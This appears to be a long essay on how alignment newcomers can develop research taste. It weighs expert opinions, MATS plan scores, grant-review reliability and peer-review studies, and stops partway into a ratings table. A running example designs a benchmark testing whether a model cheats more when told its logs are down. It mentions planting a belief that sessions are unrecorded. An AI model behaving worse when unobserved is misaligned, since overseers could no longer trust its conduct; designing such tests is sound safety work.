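In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah warns newcomers against waiting for an ideal problem or a stroke of genius before doing any practical work. He thinks taste needs both theoretical knowledge and close familiarity with the work. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which builds that familiarity without a long commitment, or doing short projects of one's own.

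Yet Olah also designed exercises that mostly involve collecting opinions, because he thinks poor feedback still helps if there is enough of it. A small model can test this. Suppose every idea has a true value, and each expert's opinion of it contains two errors. One is shared by everyone in a research school (a group of people with similar training and assumptions) and has a standard deviation of 1. The other is the expert's own and has a standard deviation of 2. The average of *n* opinions from the same school then has a standard error of √(1 + 4 ÷ *n*).

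| Opinions from one school | Error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 |

A finished project also measures an idea imperfectly, so suppose its error is 1 too. Twenty-five opinions are then nearly as informative about an idea as three months spent carrying it out, which supports Olah. But the next 75 opinions hardly help, and no number of opinions can reduce the error below 1.

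These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either error for alignment research. The result depends heavily on the shared error. If its standard deviation were 0.5, twenty-five opinions together would have an error of 0.64, well below the project's. If it were 2, their error would be 2.04, and even an unlimited number of opinions would have twice the project's error. Much of the disagreement between Olah's exercises and Chan's advice therefore depends on how often a whole school makes the same mistake, as it did about Bayesian networks.

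In the model, asking people from different schools also reduces error. If the members of each school share an error, and the two schools' errors are independent, five opinions from each school have an average error of about 0.95, which is lower than any number of opinions from one school can achieve. Olah similarly suggests that researchers find a neighboring school with different taste, state the strongest version of its view, and work out why they agree or disagree.

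Opinions are less useful for learning a general lesson than for judging one idea. If the members of a school of thought underrate all theoretical work, they will pass on that bias however many ideas they judge. By contrast, averaging the results of three completed projects with independent errors would reduce the error to about 0.58 times that of a single project.

However, errors in different projects may not be independent. A newcomer who codes badly will see many good ideas fail for the same reason. Alignment has a harder problem, because experiments on current models could all be misleading in the same direction about much more capable ones. Running more of these experiments wouldn't remove that error.

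A researcher can also use both. With the original figures, the best weighted average of one project and twenty-five opinions has an error of about 0.73, provided their errors are independent. Olah adds that a researcher can get more real results with almost no effort by watching for other people to try an idea the researcher has already had, then comparing the outcome with the one the researcher expected.

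### Plan scores at MATS

MATS has graded research plans for several years, so its records allow a rough test of whether fellows who write good plans also do good research. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the plans' scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and with the fellows' later publications. SRP and FRP stand for "scholar research plan" and "final research plan", two versions of the assignment.

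The analysis uses rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same people. A value of 1 means the order is identical, −1 means it is reversed, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. The intervals below are approximate 95 percent ranges for the correlation with mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings | Approximate interval | Correlation with having published |
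|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 |

The correlations with the number of publications were 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04. The publication results are described in the analysis as "generally positive", but two of the six are negative and all are too close to zero to mean much.

It also describes the link with mentors' ratings as decreasing, which the data don't establish. The intervals overlap heavily, and if the link hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between cohorts 7 and 9 more than a quarter of the time. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0.00 to 0.25. A plan's score may predict a mentor's rating of the fellow slightly, but not well enough to be useful for judging individuals.

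The analysis deserves some caution because it is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website, and it is unclear whether MATS endorses it. MATS's overview of the analysis (2026), dated May 10, reports that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts. But a commenter writing on MATS's behalf in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* said that mentor ratings were among the measures that had consistently increased. The two accounts may be based on different data, but the conflict is a reason not to treat the figures as official.

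Even if the figures are right, they don't show that plans fail to capture good judgment. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission, according to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. They don't rate the quality of the project a fellow chose. The ratings also look mostly like a single overall impression, which suggests a halo effect, where a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates the fellow highly on everything. Publications are a questionable standard too, since a fellow can publish a competent paper on an unimportant question, and the most recent fellows had little time to publish.

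MATS also has data only on people it selected, who therefore differ less from one another than applicants do. Suppose plan scores would correlate at 0.30 with later ratings if every applicant wrote a plan and joined the program. If selection halved the spread in the scores, the correlation among fellows would be only about 0.16.

A coding test shows the same pattern. It predicted fairly well which applicants would get into MATS, but its scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings of those who did. Coding ability is presumably still useful in machine learning research. The test had already helped remove the weaker coders, and the remaining fellows differed in other ways that mentors cared about more.

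### What the taste test can predict

MATS also has records of the research-taste test that 393 applicants took for summer 2026. It calculated that the test had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.634, with a 95 percent interval of 0.570 to 0.694. AUC is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another, so a coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test would have an AUC of 1.

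The comparison here was between applicants ranked by at least one stream and those ranked by none. A stream is a mentor, or group of mentors, that selects its own fellows. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that being ranked doesn't guarantee an offer. Streams ranked 103 of the 393 test-takers.

The test does better than chance but would be a poor filter by itself. Streams ranked 47 percent of the applicants in the top grade, "exceeds expectations", and 12 percent of those in the bottom one. But so few applicants received the top grade that 77 of the 103 ranked applicants came from outside it. Adding the first part of the test to MATS's existing composite score raised the AUC by only about 0.05, and the true improvement could be close to zero.

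Applicants took the test only if their streams used it, and those who took it had stronger applications on average. According to the analysis, this suggests that the AUC is too high, but it could as easily be too low, since a test usually has more trouble separating people who are already similar. More importantly, nobody knows yet whether the high scorers will choose better research problems, because the summer 2026 fellows had just started when MATS's data ended.

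### Ideas before and after the experiments

A much more direct test is to rate ideas, carry them out and rate them again. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with 43 ideas for research on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored all of them in an earlier study.

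Si and colleagues let 43 experienced researchers choose preferred topics, then randomly assigned each one an idea without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines (existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the results, also without knowing the ideas' source.

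The table gives average scores out of ten before and after the experiments, and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Measure | Expert ideas, before and after | Correlation | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65, 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.17 |
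| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38, 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas began with higher scores than the expert ideas on every measure and ended with lower ones. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

The correlations matter more for people learning to judge research. The experts' ideas kept almost the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the first reviewers were about right for the group as a whole. But their scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. If three ideas first score 3, 5 and 7 and later score 7, 5 and 3, the average stays the same even though the first reviewers got the order exactly backward.

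These correlations are very imprecise because each group is small. For the overall scores of the expert ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The study is good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, and much weaker evidence that they couldn't tell good human ideas from bad ones.

The reviews suggest why prediction was so hard. Reviewers who had only the idea often assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would then be interesting. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and depended entirely on the experiments. After reading the results, reviewers paid much more attention to weak baselines, unsuitable measurements and computing costs. One AI idea had impressed a reviewer because the plan was for native speakers of several languages to judge the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead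 to save time and money, and a later reviewer called the lack of human evaluation a weakness. Leaving out all six ideas with a change of this kind didn't alter the main result.

All of this supports Chan. People overlooked problems on paper that became obvious once someone had to run the experiment. It also suggests questions a reviewer could ask earlier, such as whether the dataset exists. One AI idea relied on data that didn't exist, so its executor had to remove that experiment.

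The study differs from ordinary research in ways that probably weaken the link between the idea and the result. The researchers were carrying out someone else's idea and couldn't improve its central method when it started to fail, as they normally would with their own. Si and colleagues also limited the ideas to new ways of prompting language models. Experts may find it easier or harder to predict whether a theoretical argument will hold up, but the study didn't test this. The final scores were also opinions, although the people giving them could see how the experiments had turned out.

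### How far experts agree

If opinions about a research plan are to replace results, it matters whether experts agree about the same plan. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by imitating the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and neither their scores nor their written critiques showed agreement about quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

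Pier explains in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer turned weaknesses into scores very consistently, but different reviewers used different conversions. Three weaknesses might mean a good score from one reviewer and a poor one from another. A fellow whose plan gets 60 from one grader would therefore learn more from the list of weaknesses than from the number.

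The finding of no agreement applies to a narrow group, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue that a study of only the best proposals can easily produce a reliability estimate of zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range. They used 72 proposals from a biomedical program, including the weak ones, each with three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37, meaning 37 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between proposals. When they considered only the top proposals, their estimates fell and were sometimes exactly zero.

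Reliability depends on how much proposals vary in quality as well as on how accurate reviewers are. If the true quality of proposals has a standard deviation of 1 and a reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1.3, reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.69), or 0.37. Among proposals with half that spread in quality, it is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.69), or 0.13, although the reviewers are just as accurate. Averaging three reviewers' scores over the full range would raise reliability from 0.37 to about 0.64.

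In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, while 24.1 percent came from the applications, some of which were harder to agree on. This suggests that different scoring habits aren't the main reason reviewers disagree. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, so finding more specialized mentors probably won't spare a newcomer from conflicting opinions.

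Two experts can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose the value of ideas has a standard deviation of 1, and the shared and individual errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, as in the earlier model. The correlation between two experts' opinions would then be (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33, close to the figure for the 72 proposals. Half of that agreement would come from the ideas' real value and half from the shared error. Agreement could be the same if there were no shared error and the ideas varied more in value, so we can't tell from these studies how large the shared error is.

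Discussion can create shared errors as well. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports reviewers' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so the panels had not converged on the same judgments. Fellows who want independent opinions of a plan will need to collect them before the readers talk to each other.

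Even if scores were reliable, a funder would still need them to predict results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that almost all of this predictive power came from the top 2 percent of scores. For grants in the top 20 percent as a whole, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

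Reviewers may be better at recognizing poor proposals than at choosing among good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81 to 82 percent of the time for weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because the weaker applications covered a wider range of scores, so two reviewers could differ about how bad one was while both rejecting it. Still, a mentor is probably more useful for helping to drop the worst five of ten ideas than for ranking the other five.

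### Predicting success and teaching judgment

Whether a plan's score predicts success is a separate question from whether writing the plan taught the fellow anything. Suppose writing a plan improved every fellow's next project by the same amount. The fellows' ranking would stay the same, so the correlation between plan scores and results could be zero even though the exercise had helped everyone.

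Good teaching can even weaken the correlation between proposal scores and research results. A fellow whose draft scores 50 might discover a fatal flaw and redesign the project, while one whose draft scores 90 changes nothing. If both projects then turn out equally well, the scores will look useless because the fellow with the weaker plan learned from it. Scores could also predict results very well without anyone having learned from writing, since able researchers may both write better plans and do better research.

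The weak correlations at MATS therefore don't settle whether fellows should write plans. MATS recommends keeping the plans as a "forcing function" that makes fellows think their projects through, while using mentors' ratings to judge how they did. Si and colleagues' study can't settle the question either, because the people who wrote the ideas didn't carry them out, and nobody measured whether writing had improved their judgment.

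A fellow who keeps revising plans to raise their scores is learning what graders like. If those scores predict results poorly, getting better at earning them won't lead to better projects. Any benefit would have to come from thinking the project through, from the reasons in a reader's comments, or from comparing the plan with what happened.

That comparison requires doing the research. Nanda recommends writing down explicit predictions, checking them against the results, and asking whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or bad judgment. The newcomer might write that the probe has a 70 percent chance of flagging common misconceptions, run the test that week, and find that it flags almost none. A single miss at 70 percent proves little, but after twenty such predictions the newcomer would know whether the number that came true was closer to the expected fourteen or to eight.

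## Does reviewing make people better at producing research

A fellow can review dozens of proposals in the time it takes to finish one project, so reviewing would be a very quick way to train judgment if the skill carried over to the fellow's own research. Classroom experiments suggest that students who comment on one another's papers later write somewhat better papers. It is much less clear that commenting helps anyone decide what to study, because a reviewer starts from an idea that someone else has found and chosen.

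### One idea from both sides

The newcomer's benchmark tests whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Suppose the draft proposal gives the model 200 office tasks in two versions. One version includes a note that staff read the model's logs, and the other includes a note that the logging system is down. The benchmark compares how often the model cheats in each version.

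A peer could review this draft in an evening and find several possible faults. The model might not believe the note, or it might take the remark about broken logging as a sign of a test and behave especially well. The note could also change the model's behavior in a more mundane way, such as by implying that the task isn't important. 200 tasks may also be too few. The reviewer then has to weigh these faults, and should probably decide that disbelief matters most, because adding tasks wouldn't fix it.

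The newcomer had to make quite different decisions. They began with a vague worry about unobserved models, which could have led to several other studies. They could have searched the model's internal activity for signs that it represents being watched, compared its behavior in tests with logs of real use, or trained it on documents stating that nobody records certain sessions, to make it more likely to believe this. The newcomer had no draft to react to, and nobody told them how many options to consider before choosing one.

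More decisions come up once the work starts. Suppose that in week three the model cheats on 4 of the 200 tasks when it thinks staff are reading the logs and on 6 when it thinks they aren't. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the true rates were 2 and 3 percent, the newcomer would need about 3,800 tasks in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They can pay for those, look for tasks that tempt the model more, or drop the project. Someone who reviews the paper sees only the option the newcomer chose, and if the newcomer dropped the project, there is no paper to review.

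| Part of research taste | Reviewer | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | Receives one | Has to find one |
| Coming up with alternatives | Optional | Necessary |
| Predicting whether a method will work | Yes for a proposal, but a finished paper gives the result | Yes |
| Finding faults and weighing them | The main task | Has to do this to their own work |
| Designing the next experiment | Only if the review calls for one | Every few days |
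| Deciding when to stop | Rarely | Yes |

Reviewing mostly trains people to evaluate ideas, and how much this helps a researcher depends on how many ideas they have. Suppose the values of a newcomer's ideas are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they pursue the idea that looks best to them. Their expected advantage over picking at random is the correlation between their judgment and the ideas' true value, multiplied by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per idea. That maximum is 0.56 for two ideas and 1.54 for ten.

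If practice at reviewing raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected advantage for someone with ten ideas rises from 0.46 to 0.77 standard deviations. For someone with two ideas, it rises only from 0.17 to 0.28, and someone with a single idea gains nothing because they have no other ideas to choose from. The practice may still help them repair the idea's faults, which this model leaves out. Many newcomers arrive with one idea they are excited about and would probably benefit more from learning to come up with others.

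### Experiments in writing classes

Cho and MacArthur (2011), in *Learning by reviewing*, randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. One group rated and commented on their peers' papers, another read the same papers without commenting, and the third did neither. All the students then wrote a paper of the same kind on a different topic. The reviewers wrote significantly better papers than either other group.

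Comparing the reviewers with a group that only read helps rule out the possibility that the reviewers did better simply because they had seen more examples. Reviewers who pointed out more problems and suggested more solutions also tended to write better papers, although this may only mean that good writers notice more problems.

The experiment was small, with about 20 students in each group. A comparison of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching method. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it usually overestimates it. The students also wrote in the same format they had just reviewed, so they didn't have to apply the skill to a very different task.

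Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students learning English as an additional language in nine beginning and intermediate classes. Students in four classes spent the semester reviewing anonymous essays, while those in the other five learned to revise in response to comments. Everyone wrote a 30-minute essay at the start and another at the end, and at least two raters scored each one. Overall, the reviewers improved more.

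Lundstrom and Baker compared criticizing a stranger's essay with revising a stranger's essay. Both groups worked on the same sample essays by students outside their classes. The reviewers wrote suggestions in the margins, and the "receivers" rewrote passages using suggestions that were already there. As *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)* explains, the receivers never got comments on their own writing. The experiment therefore didn't test whether fellows would learn more from reviewing a peer's plan than from a mentor's comments on their own, although the paper's title could easily give that impression.

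The reviewers' advantage also came mainly from the beginners, whose organization, development and coherence improved more than the receivers' did. The intermediate groups did not differ significantly. Lundstrom and Baker suspected that many intermediate students had already gained what they could from peer review in earlier courses. Among intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, the reviewers did improve more. But those students could have done peer review in another country, as the same blog post points out, and testing a subgroup after finding no overall difference makes a chance result more likely. Lundstrom and Baker also assigned whole classes to each method, so better teachers could account for part of the gap.

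If the benefit of reviewing does come early, how much a fellow gains depends heavily on how much they have already reviewed. A recent graduate might learn a great deal from their first five reviews, while someone who has reviewed for machine learning conferences for years might learn almost nothing from five more.

### The average effect

Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) summarizes a 2020 meta-analysis by Double and colleagues, which combined 54 studies of peer assessment that had control groups. On average, peer assessment raised academic performance by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The effect was smaller among university students, at 0.21, enough to move the same student to the 58th.

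This average can't show how much of the benefit comes from reviewing, because in nearly all the studies students both gave and received assessments. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so a program can't count on getting the average effect. Many of the studies compared whole classes without accounting for differences between them. In studies that assigned individual students rather than whole classes, the estimated effect was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

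The most relevant figures for research training are those on transfer to new work. Peer assessment improved students' performance by 0.42 standard deviations when they did a similar task on a different topic. For a different kind of task, such as a final exam after peer assessment of an assignment, the estimated improvement was 0.21 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The two estimates also don't differ significantly from each other, so they only weakly suggest that the benefit shrinks as the tasks become less similar. Choosing a research project after reviewing other people's papers requires more transfer than either case.

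Another meta-analysis, *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, covered 24 studies and found a much larger benefit. Peer feedback improved university students' writing by 0.91 standard deviations compared with no feedback, though the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42.

Both meta-analyses also compared peer assessment with self-assessment, which a fellow can do alone. Peer assessment had the larger effect, by 0.23 standard deviations in the 2020 analysis (not significant) and 0.33 in the analysis of university writing (barely significant). Subtracting these differences from the effects of peer assessment against no assessment gives an estimate for self-assessment of 0.08 in the 2020 analysis and 0.58 in the other. These estimates are crude because the comparisons come from different sets of studies, but only the second suggests that a fellow could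 get most of the benefit by carefully reviewing their own draft.

The experiment in *Interactive learning through web-mediated peer review of student science reports* is closer to research, because its 77 science undergraduates wrote reports on toxicology experiments they had run. Students randomly assigned to any part of peer review revised their drafts more than students who reviewed only their own. More revisions aren't necessarily better ones, though, and because the experiments were already finished, students could only improve how they reported them, not which experiments they chose to run.

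### How commenting could improve the commenter's work

When Nicol, Thomson and Breslin (2014) asked engineering students what they thought about while reviewing their peers' work, most described comparing it with their own. A student who had only named a material might notice that a peer had explained why they chose theirs. After several such comparisons, the student knows some of the ways a report can be better or worse, and can check their next draft against them without help.

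The same thing could happen to the newcomer with the benchmark. Suppose they review a peer's plan for a different benchmark, and the plan includes a check that the model believes the benchmark's cover story. If their own plan has no such check, they can add one that evening, and they will probably remember to include one in their next plan too.

Education researchers have suggested other explanations. Reviewers may learn to read their own work as a stranger would, or the effort of explaining a comment may force them to rethink the subject. The best exercise depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers learn mainly by comparison, fellows should write their own plan before reviewing several plans for the same problem. If they learn mainly by explaining, a reviewer who writes a paragraph on one fault will learn more than one who fills in ten scores. And if they mainly learn to read as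 strangers, they will write more clearly but won't necessarily choose better projects.

Cho and MacArthur's experiment gives some evidence that explaining helps reviewers learn. Students who had to comment on papers did better than students who only read them, though both groups could compare papers. Having to comment probably also makes people compare more carefully, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of explaining and comparing. The students wrote their own paper after they finished reviewing, so what they learned must have lasted until then and carried over to a new topic.

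A standard built by comparing examples can only cover qualities in which the examples differ. In a writing class, the teacher sets the assignment, so the papers differ mostly in how well students carried it out. A fellow who reviews ten plans for measuring deception might learn to spot a weak control, but will learn little about whether measuring deception was the right project. To learn that, they would need to review plans that tackle different problems and later find out which problems were worth tackling.

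Experienced reviewers also tend to describe the benefit in terms of execution. BMJ's *The ‘other’ benefits of peer review* (2013) quotes an opinion piece according to which the most obvious benefit of reviewing grant applications is seeing how strong writing and clear presentation lead to success. Learning this would help a fellow get funding for a project, whether or not it was the right project to pursue.

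*Altruism as enlightened self-interest* argues that people who read only published work see too few of the problems that arise in unfinished writing. Published papers have lost many of their faults, or at least the obvious ones. This is a good reason for fellows to review one another's rough plans as well as published papers.

### Creators, managers and circus acts

The evidence on judging new ideas is better, but it concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from producing to evaluating. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) had 339 circus professionals, both act creators and managers, forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. Berg then measured the acts' popularity with more than 13,000 audience members (Roberto, 2016, *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*).

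The creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than the managers did, according to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, but they had no such advantage with their own acts, whose success they tended to overestimate. The trade magazine CU Management adds that creators did better largely because they could see the value of unconventional acts.

The managers did no better than a panel of ordinary observers with no circus background, as Quartz reports in *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers*. Managers choose between other people's ideas as part of their job, so this result counts against the view that criticism alone trains taste.

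Creators' advantage could have other explanations. A manager who turns down an act may never find out how it would have done, so years of evaluating can provide very little feedback. People who become creators may also have had better judgment of new acts to begin with. Berg also ran a lab experiment, and its results suggest that the advantage may come from the creator's role, which combines generating ideas with evaluating them, whereas managers only evaluate. This makes it less likely that the difference is due only to who becomes a creator.

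Berg also found that creators who had previously succeeded with poor ideas had less of an advantage over managers. Researchers can learn the wrong lesson in the same way. If a fellow's weak benchmark gets into a good conference because its topic is fashionable, the fellow may conclude that the benchmark was good.

Alignment mentors are mostly creators in Berg's sense, since they do research themselves. Grantmakers and program staff who assess research without doing any are closer to his managers. The comparison is limited because Berg only needed to predict popularity with an audience, whose reaction is available almost immediately. An alignment idea can be popular with other researchers for years before anyone learns whether it reduces risk.

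Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) quotes Berg's advice that an organization trying to innovate may do better not to separate creators and managers completely. A review exercise could apply this by having reviewers read only a proposal's question, then spend ten minutes listing ways to answer it before reading the rest. A reviewer of the benchmark who had thought of training the model on documents about unrecorded sessions would be more likely to notice that the draft depends on the model believing a note, and could suggest an alternative. This adds ten minutes to a review that takes an evening, so it is worth trying even if the benefit is small.

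### Reading a paper to design the next one

The CREATE method, which Hoskins and colleagues developed for teaching science, has students generate ideas as part of reading. *Teach different* lists the steps as Consider, Read, Elucidate the hypothesis, Analyze and interpret the data, and Think of the next Experiment.

In one teaching method, teachers remove the title, authors' names, journal and abstract from a journal article, then hand out the rest in pieces. *Teaching the process of science with primary literature* explains that this lets students work on the data without being influenced by the authors' conclusions. In the evolution course described in *Using primary literature on SARS‐CoV‐2 to promote student learning about evolution*, students read four papers this way, one section per class. They start with the introduction and map how its main concepts connect. By the end of the method,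 students design the next experiment and judge one another's designs.

In that last stage, students come up with experiments and choose between them, two parts of research taste that an ordinary review can leave out. This is still much easier than starting a project, because the paper supplies the question, the methods and a result to build on. If the original team has published a sequel, students can also compare their designs with what the team did next. They can learn from the comparison even when the designs differ, though the team's choice wasn't necessarily the best.

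The account of the evolution course credits CREATE with improving students' comprehension of papers, citing three earlier publications. Students need to understand a paper to design a sensible follow-up, but they can understand it perfectly and still propose a dull next experiment. A more direct measure would be to have students design a follow-up to an unfamiliar paper before and after the course, and ask scientists to rate the designs without knowing which came before and which came after.

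Hibbs (2015), in *Fill in the blanks*, describes a related exercise in which he gives students only a paper's methods and figures, with a short glossary, and asks them to work out the authors' aims and conclusions. He wants students to understand a paper before they criticize it, so that they avoid both naive acceptance and "scatter-gun critique". They have to reconstruct the reasons for each experiment, much as a fellow does when writing a plan for a project that a mentor chose.

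To give fellows some practice in choosing problems, a teacher could also hide the question. Fellows would read a few of the papers the team cited and each propose three projects before finding out what the team did. For the benchmark, the papers might be an early one on models that recognize tests and another on monitoring. Afterward, the fellows could discuss why the team's project was better or worse than theirs. This would take longer than an ordinary review and require a teacher who knows the literature well.

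### From student essays to research problems

None of these experiments tested whether reviewing improves the work of practicing researchers. The 2020 meta-analysis excluded workplace training but included studies of professional skills taught in schools and universities. Most of the evidence is about students who wrote something soon after reviewing, on a task their teacher had set. The teacher knew what a good answer looked like, whereas alignment mentors often disagree about that.

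Not all of these differences make the benefit smaller. Lundstrom and Baker found the clearest gains among beginners, and most fellows are beginners at choosing alignment problems, even if they already write well. A fellow who has never asked what a company would do with a benchmark's results could pick up the habit from a single review, but the experiments give little reason to expect that fellow to get much better at thinking of benchmarks.

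A trial with fellows would have to be large to show whether reviewing improves their choice of project. If the improvement were 0.21 standard deviations, the average benefit of peer assessment for university students, the trial would need about 356 fellows in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The total of 712 is about six times the size of MATS's largest program so far.

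Smaller trials could still be useful if they measured fellows' ability to generate ideas separately from their ability to choose between them. Each fellow would list five project ideas and pick one, and experts would score each idea out of ten without knowing which one the fellow picked. Suppose the ideas initially average 5 and the picks average 5.5. If, after a few months of reviewing, the fellows' new ideas still average 5 but their picks average 6.5, they have become better at choosing. If the new ideas average 6 and the picks average 6.5, they have become better at generating ideas but no better at choosing between them. A control group that spent the same hours on research would show how much of either change came from reviewing.

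If reviewing mainly teaches people to find and weigh faults, it should help them choose among their ideas without making the ideas themselves much better. A program could then get more out of its review sessions by having every fellow bring several ideas of their own.

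## Which kinds of feedback teach the most

When a fellow brings several ideas to a review session, the most useful people to ask for feedback are usually the busiest. A mentor could score each idea in a minute or spend an hour arguing about one of them. The type of feedback the mentor chooses affects how many fellows they can help, what each fellow learns, and how fellows are likely to misuse the feedback.

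### Six responses to the same plan

The newcomer's first plan for testing a lie-detecting probe had a good timetable, but its theory of change was one vague sentence. Suppose the newcomer sends this version to a mentor who has built probes.

The quickest feedback a mentor can give on a proposal is a single score, such as five out of ten. The newcomer then knows that the mentor isn't impressed, but not why. They might guess that the experiment is too small and spend a week adding a third dataset without fixing the real fault.

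A rubric helps the newcomer see which part of the plan needs work. On the MATS rubric, the plan scored much worse for its reasons than for its activities. But the newcomer can raise the low scores by justifying the same experiment more persuasively.

Written comments can give both a reason and something to do. When the mentor asked for one situation in which the probe would prevent harm, the newcomer redesigned the experiment. Comments work less well when there are too many. If that request is the seventh of twelve notes, between a missing citation and an unclear chart label, the newcomer may fix the eleven easy things and run out of time for the request.

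In a live discussion, the mentor can follow up on the newcomer's answers. For example, if the newcomer says that staff would investigate every alarm, the mentor can ask how many alarms that would be. If the model makes 5,000 code changes a week and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff would have 50 false alarms a week. If the newcomer hasn't thought about this, both of them find out within a minute. But the mentor may also work out the solution while the newcomer nods, and a week later the newcomer may remember the conclusion but not be able to reproduce the argument.

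In a side-by-side comparison, the mentor reads this plan next to one that tests lies nobody instructed the model to tell, then says which is better and why. The mentor doesn't have to decide what a score of five means, which avoids the problem of reviewers giving different scores for the same weaknesses. But the better of two plans may still not be worth three months of work. Ranking six plans can also take ten comparisons, even if the mentor chooses the pairs efficiently.

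Finally, the newcomer can write their own verdict before seeing the mentor's. Suppose they write that the plan's main weakness is having only two datasets, and the mentor has written that nobody would act on the result. Besides learning about the plan, the newcomer learns that they look for faults in the method before asking who needs the answer. Having their verdict in writing also makes it harder to believe that they had more or less seen the mentor's point already.

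The times in the table are rough guesses for one plan of two to five pages, including the time to read it.

| Format | Expert time | What the newcomer finds out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 10 minutes | The mentor thinks the plan is mediocre | The newcomer changes the wrong part |
| Rubric | 20 minutes | The reasons are weaker than the timetable | The newcomer rewrites the story to earn points |
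| Written comments | 30 minutes | The plan describes no case in which the probe prevents harm | Minor comments crowd out the important one |
| Live discussion | 40 minutes | The newcomer hasn't considered false alarms | The mentor does the thinking |
| Side-by-side comparison | 20 minutes for two plans | Testing uninstructed lies matters more than testing a newer model | The better of two poor plans looks good |
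| Own verdict first | 30 minutes, reusable | The newcomer checks the method before asking who needs the result | The newcomer treats the mentor's verdict as an answer key |

In a program with 120 fellows, experts would need 60 hours to write comments on every plan, or 20 hours to give each plan a single score. A written verdict on a sample plan takes much less expert time per fellow because every fellow can use it. If 60 fellows judge the same plan before reading the verdict, the mentor's half hour comes to 30 seconds per fellow. However, they practice on someone else's plan and get no help with their own.

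A fellow can combine these formats by writing a verdict before receiving any of the other five kinds of feedback, and writing the verdict takes none of the mentor's time. The Alignment Journal applies the same idea by requiring reviewers to file their own report before they see the AI's.

### Olah's rating exercise

The first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* combines scores with live discussion. A newcomer writes a list of research ideas, and a mentor they respect rates each one from 1 to 10. The newcomer thinks over the ratings, then talks with the mentor about the ideas they still disagree on.

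Olah doesn't ask the newcomer to rate the ideas too, but doing so before seeing the mentor's numbers makes the disagreements much easier to find. Suppose the two of them rate six ideas like this:

| Idea | Newcomer | Mentor | Difference | Difference after adjusting for averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
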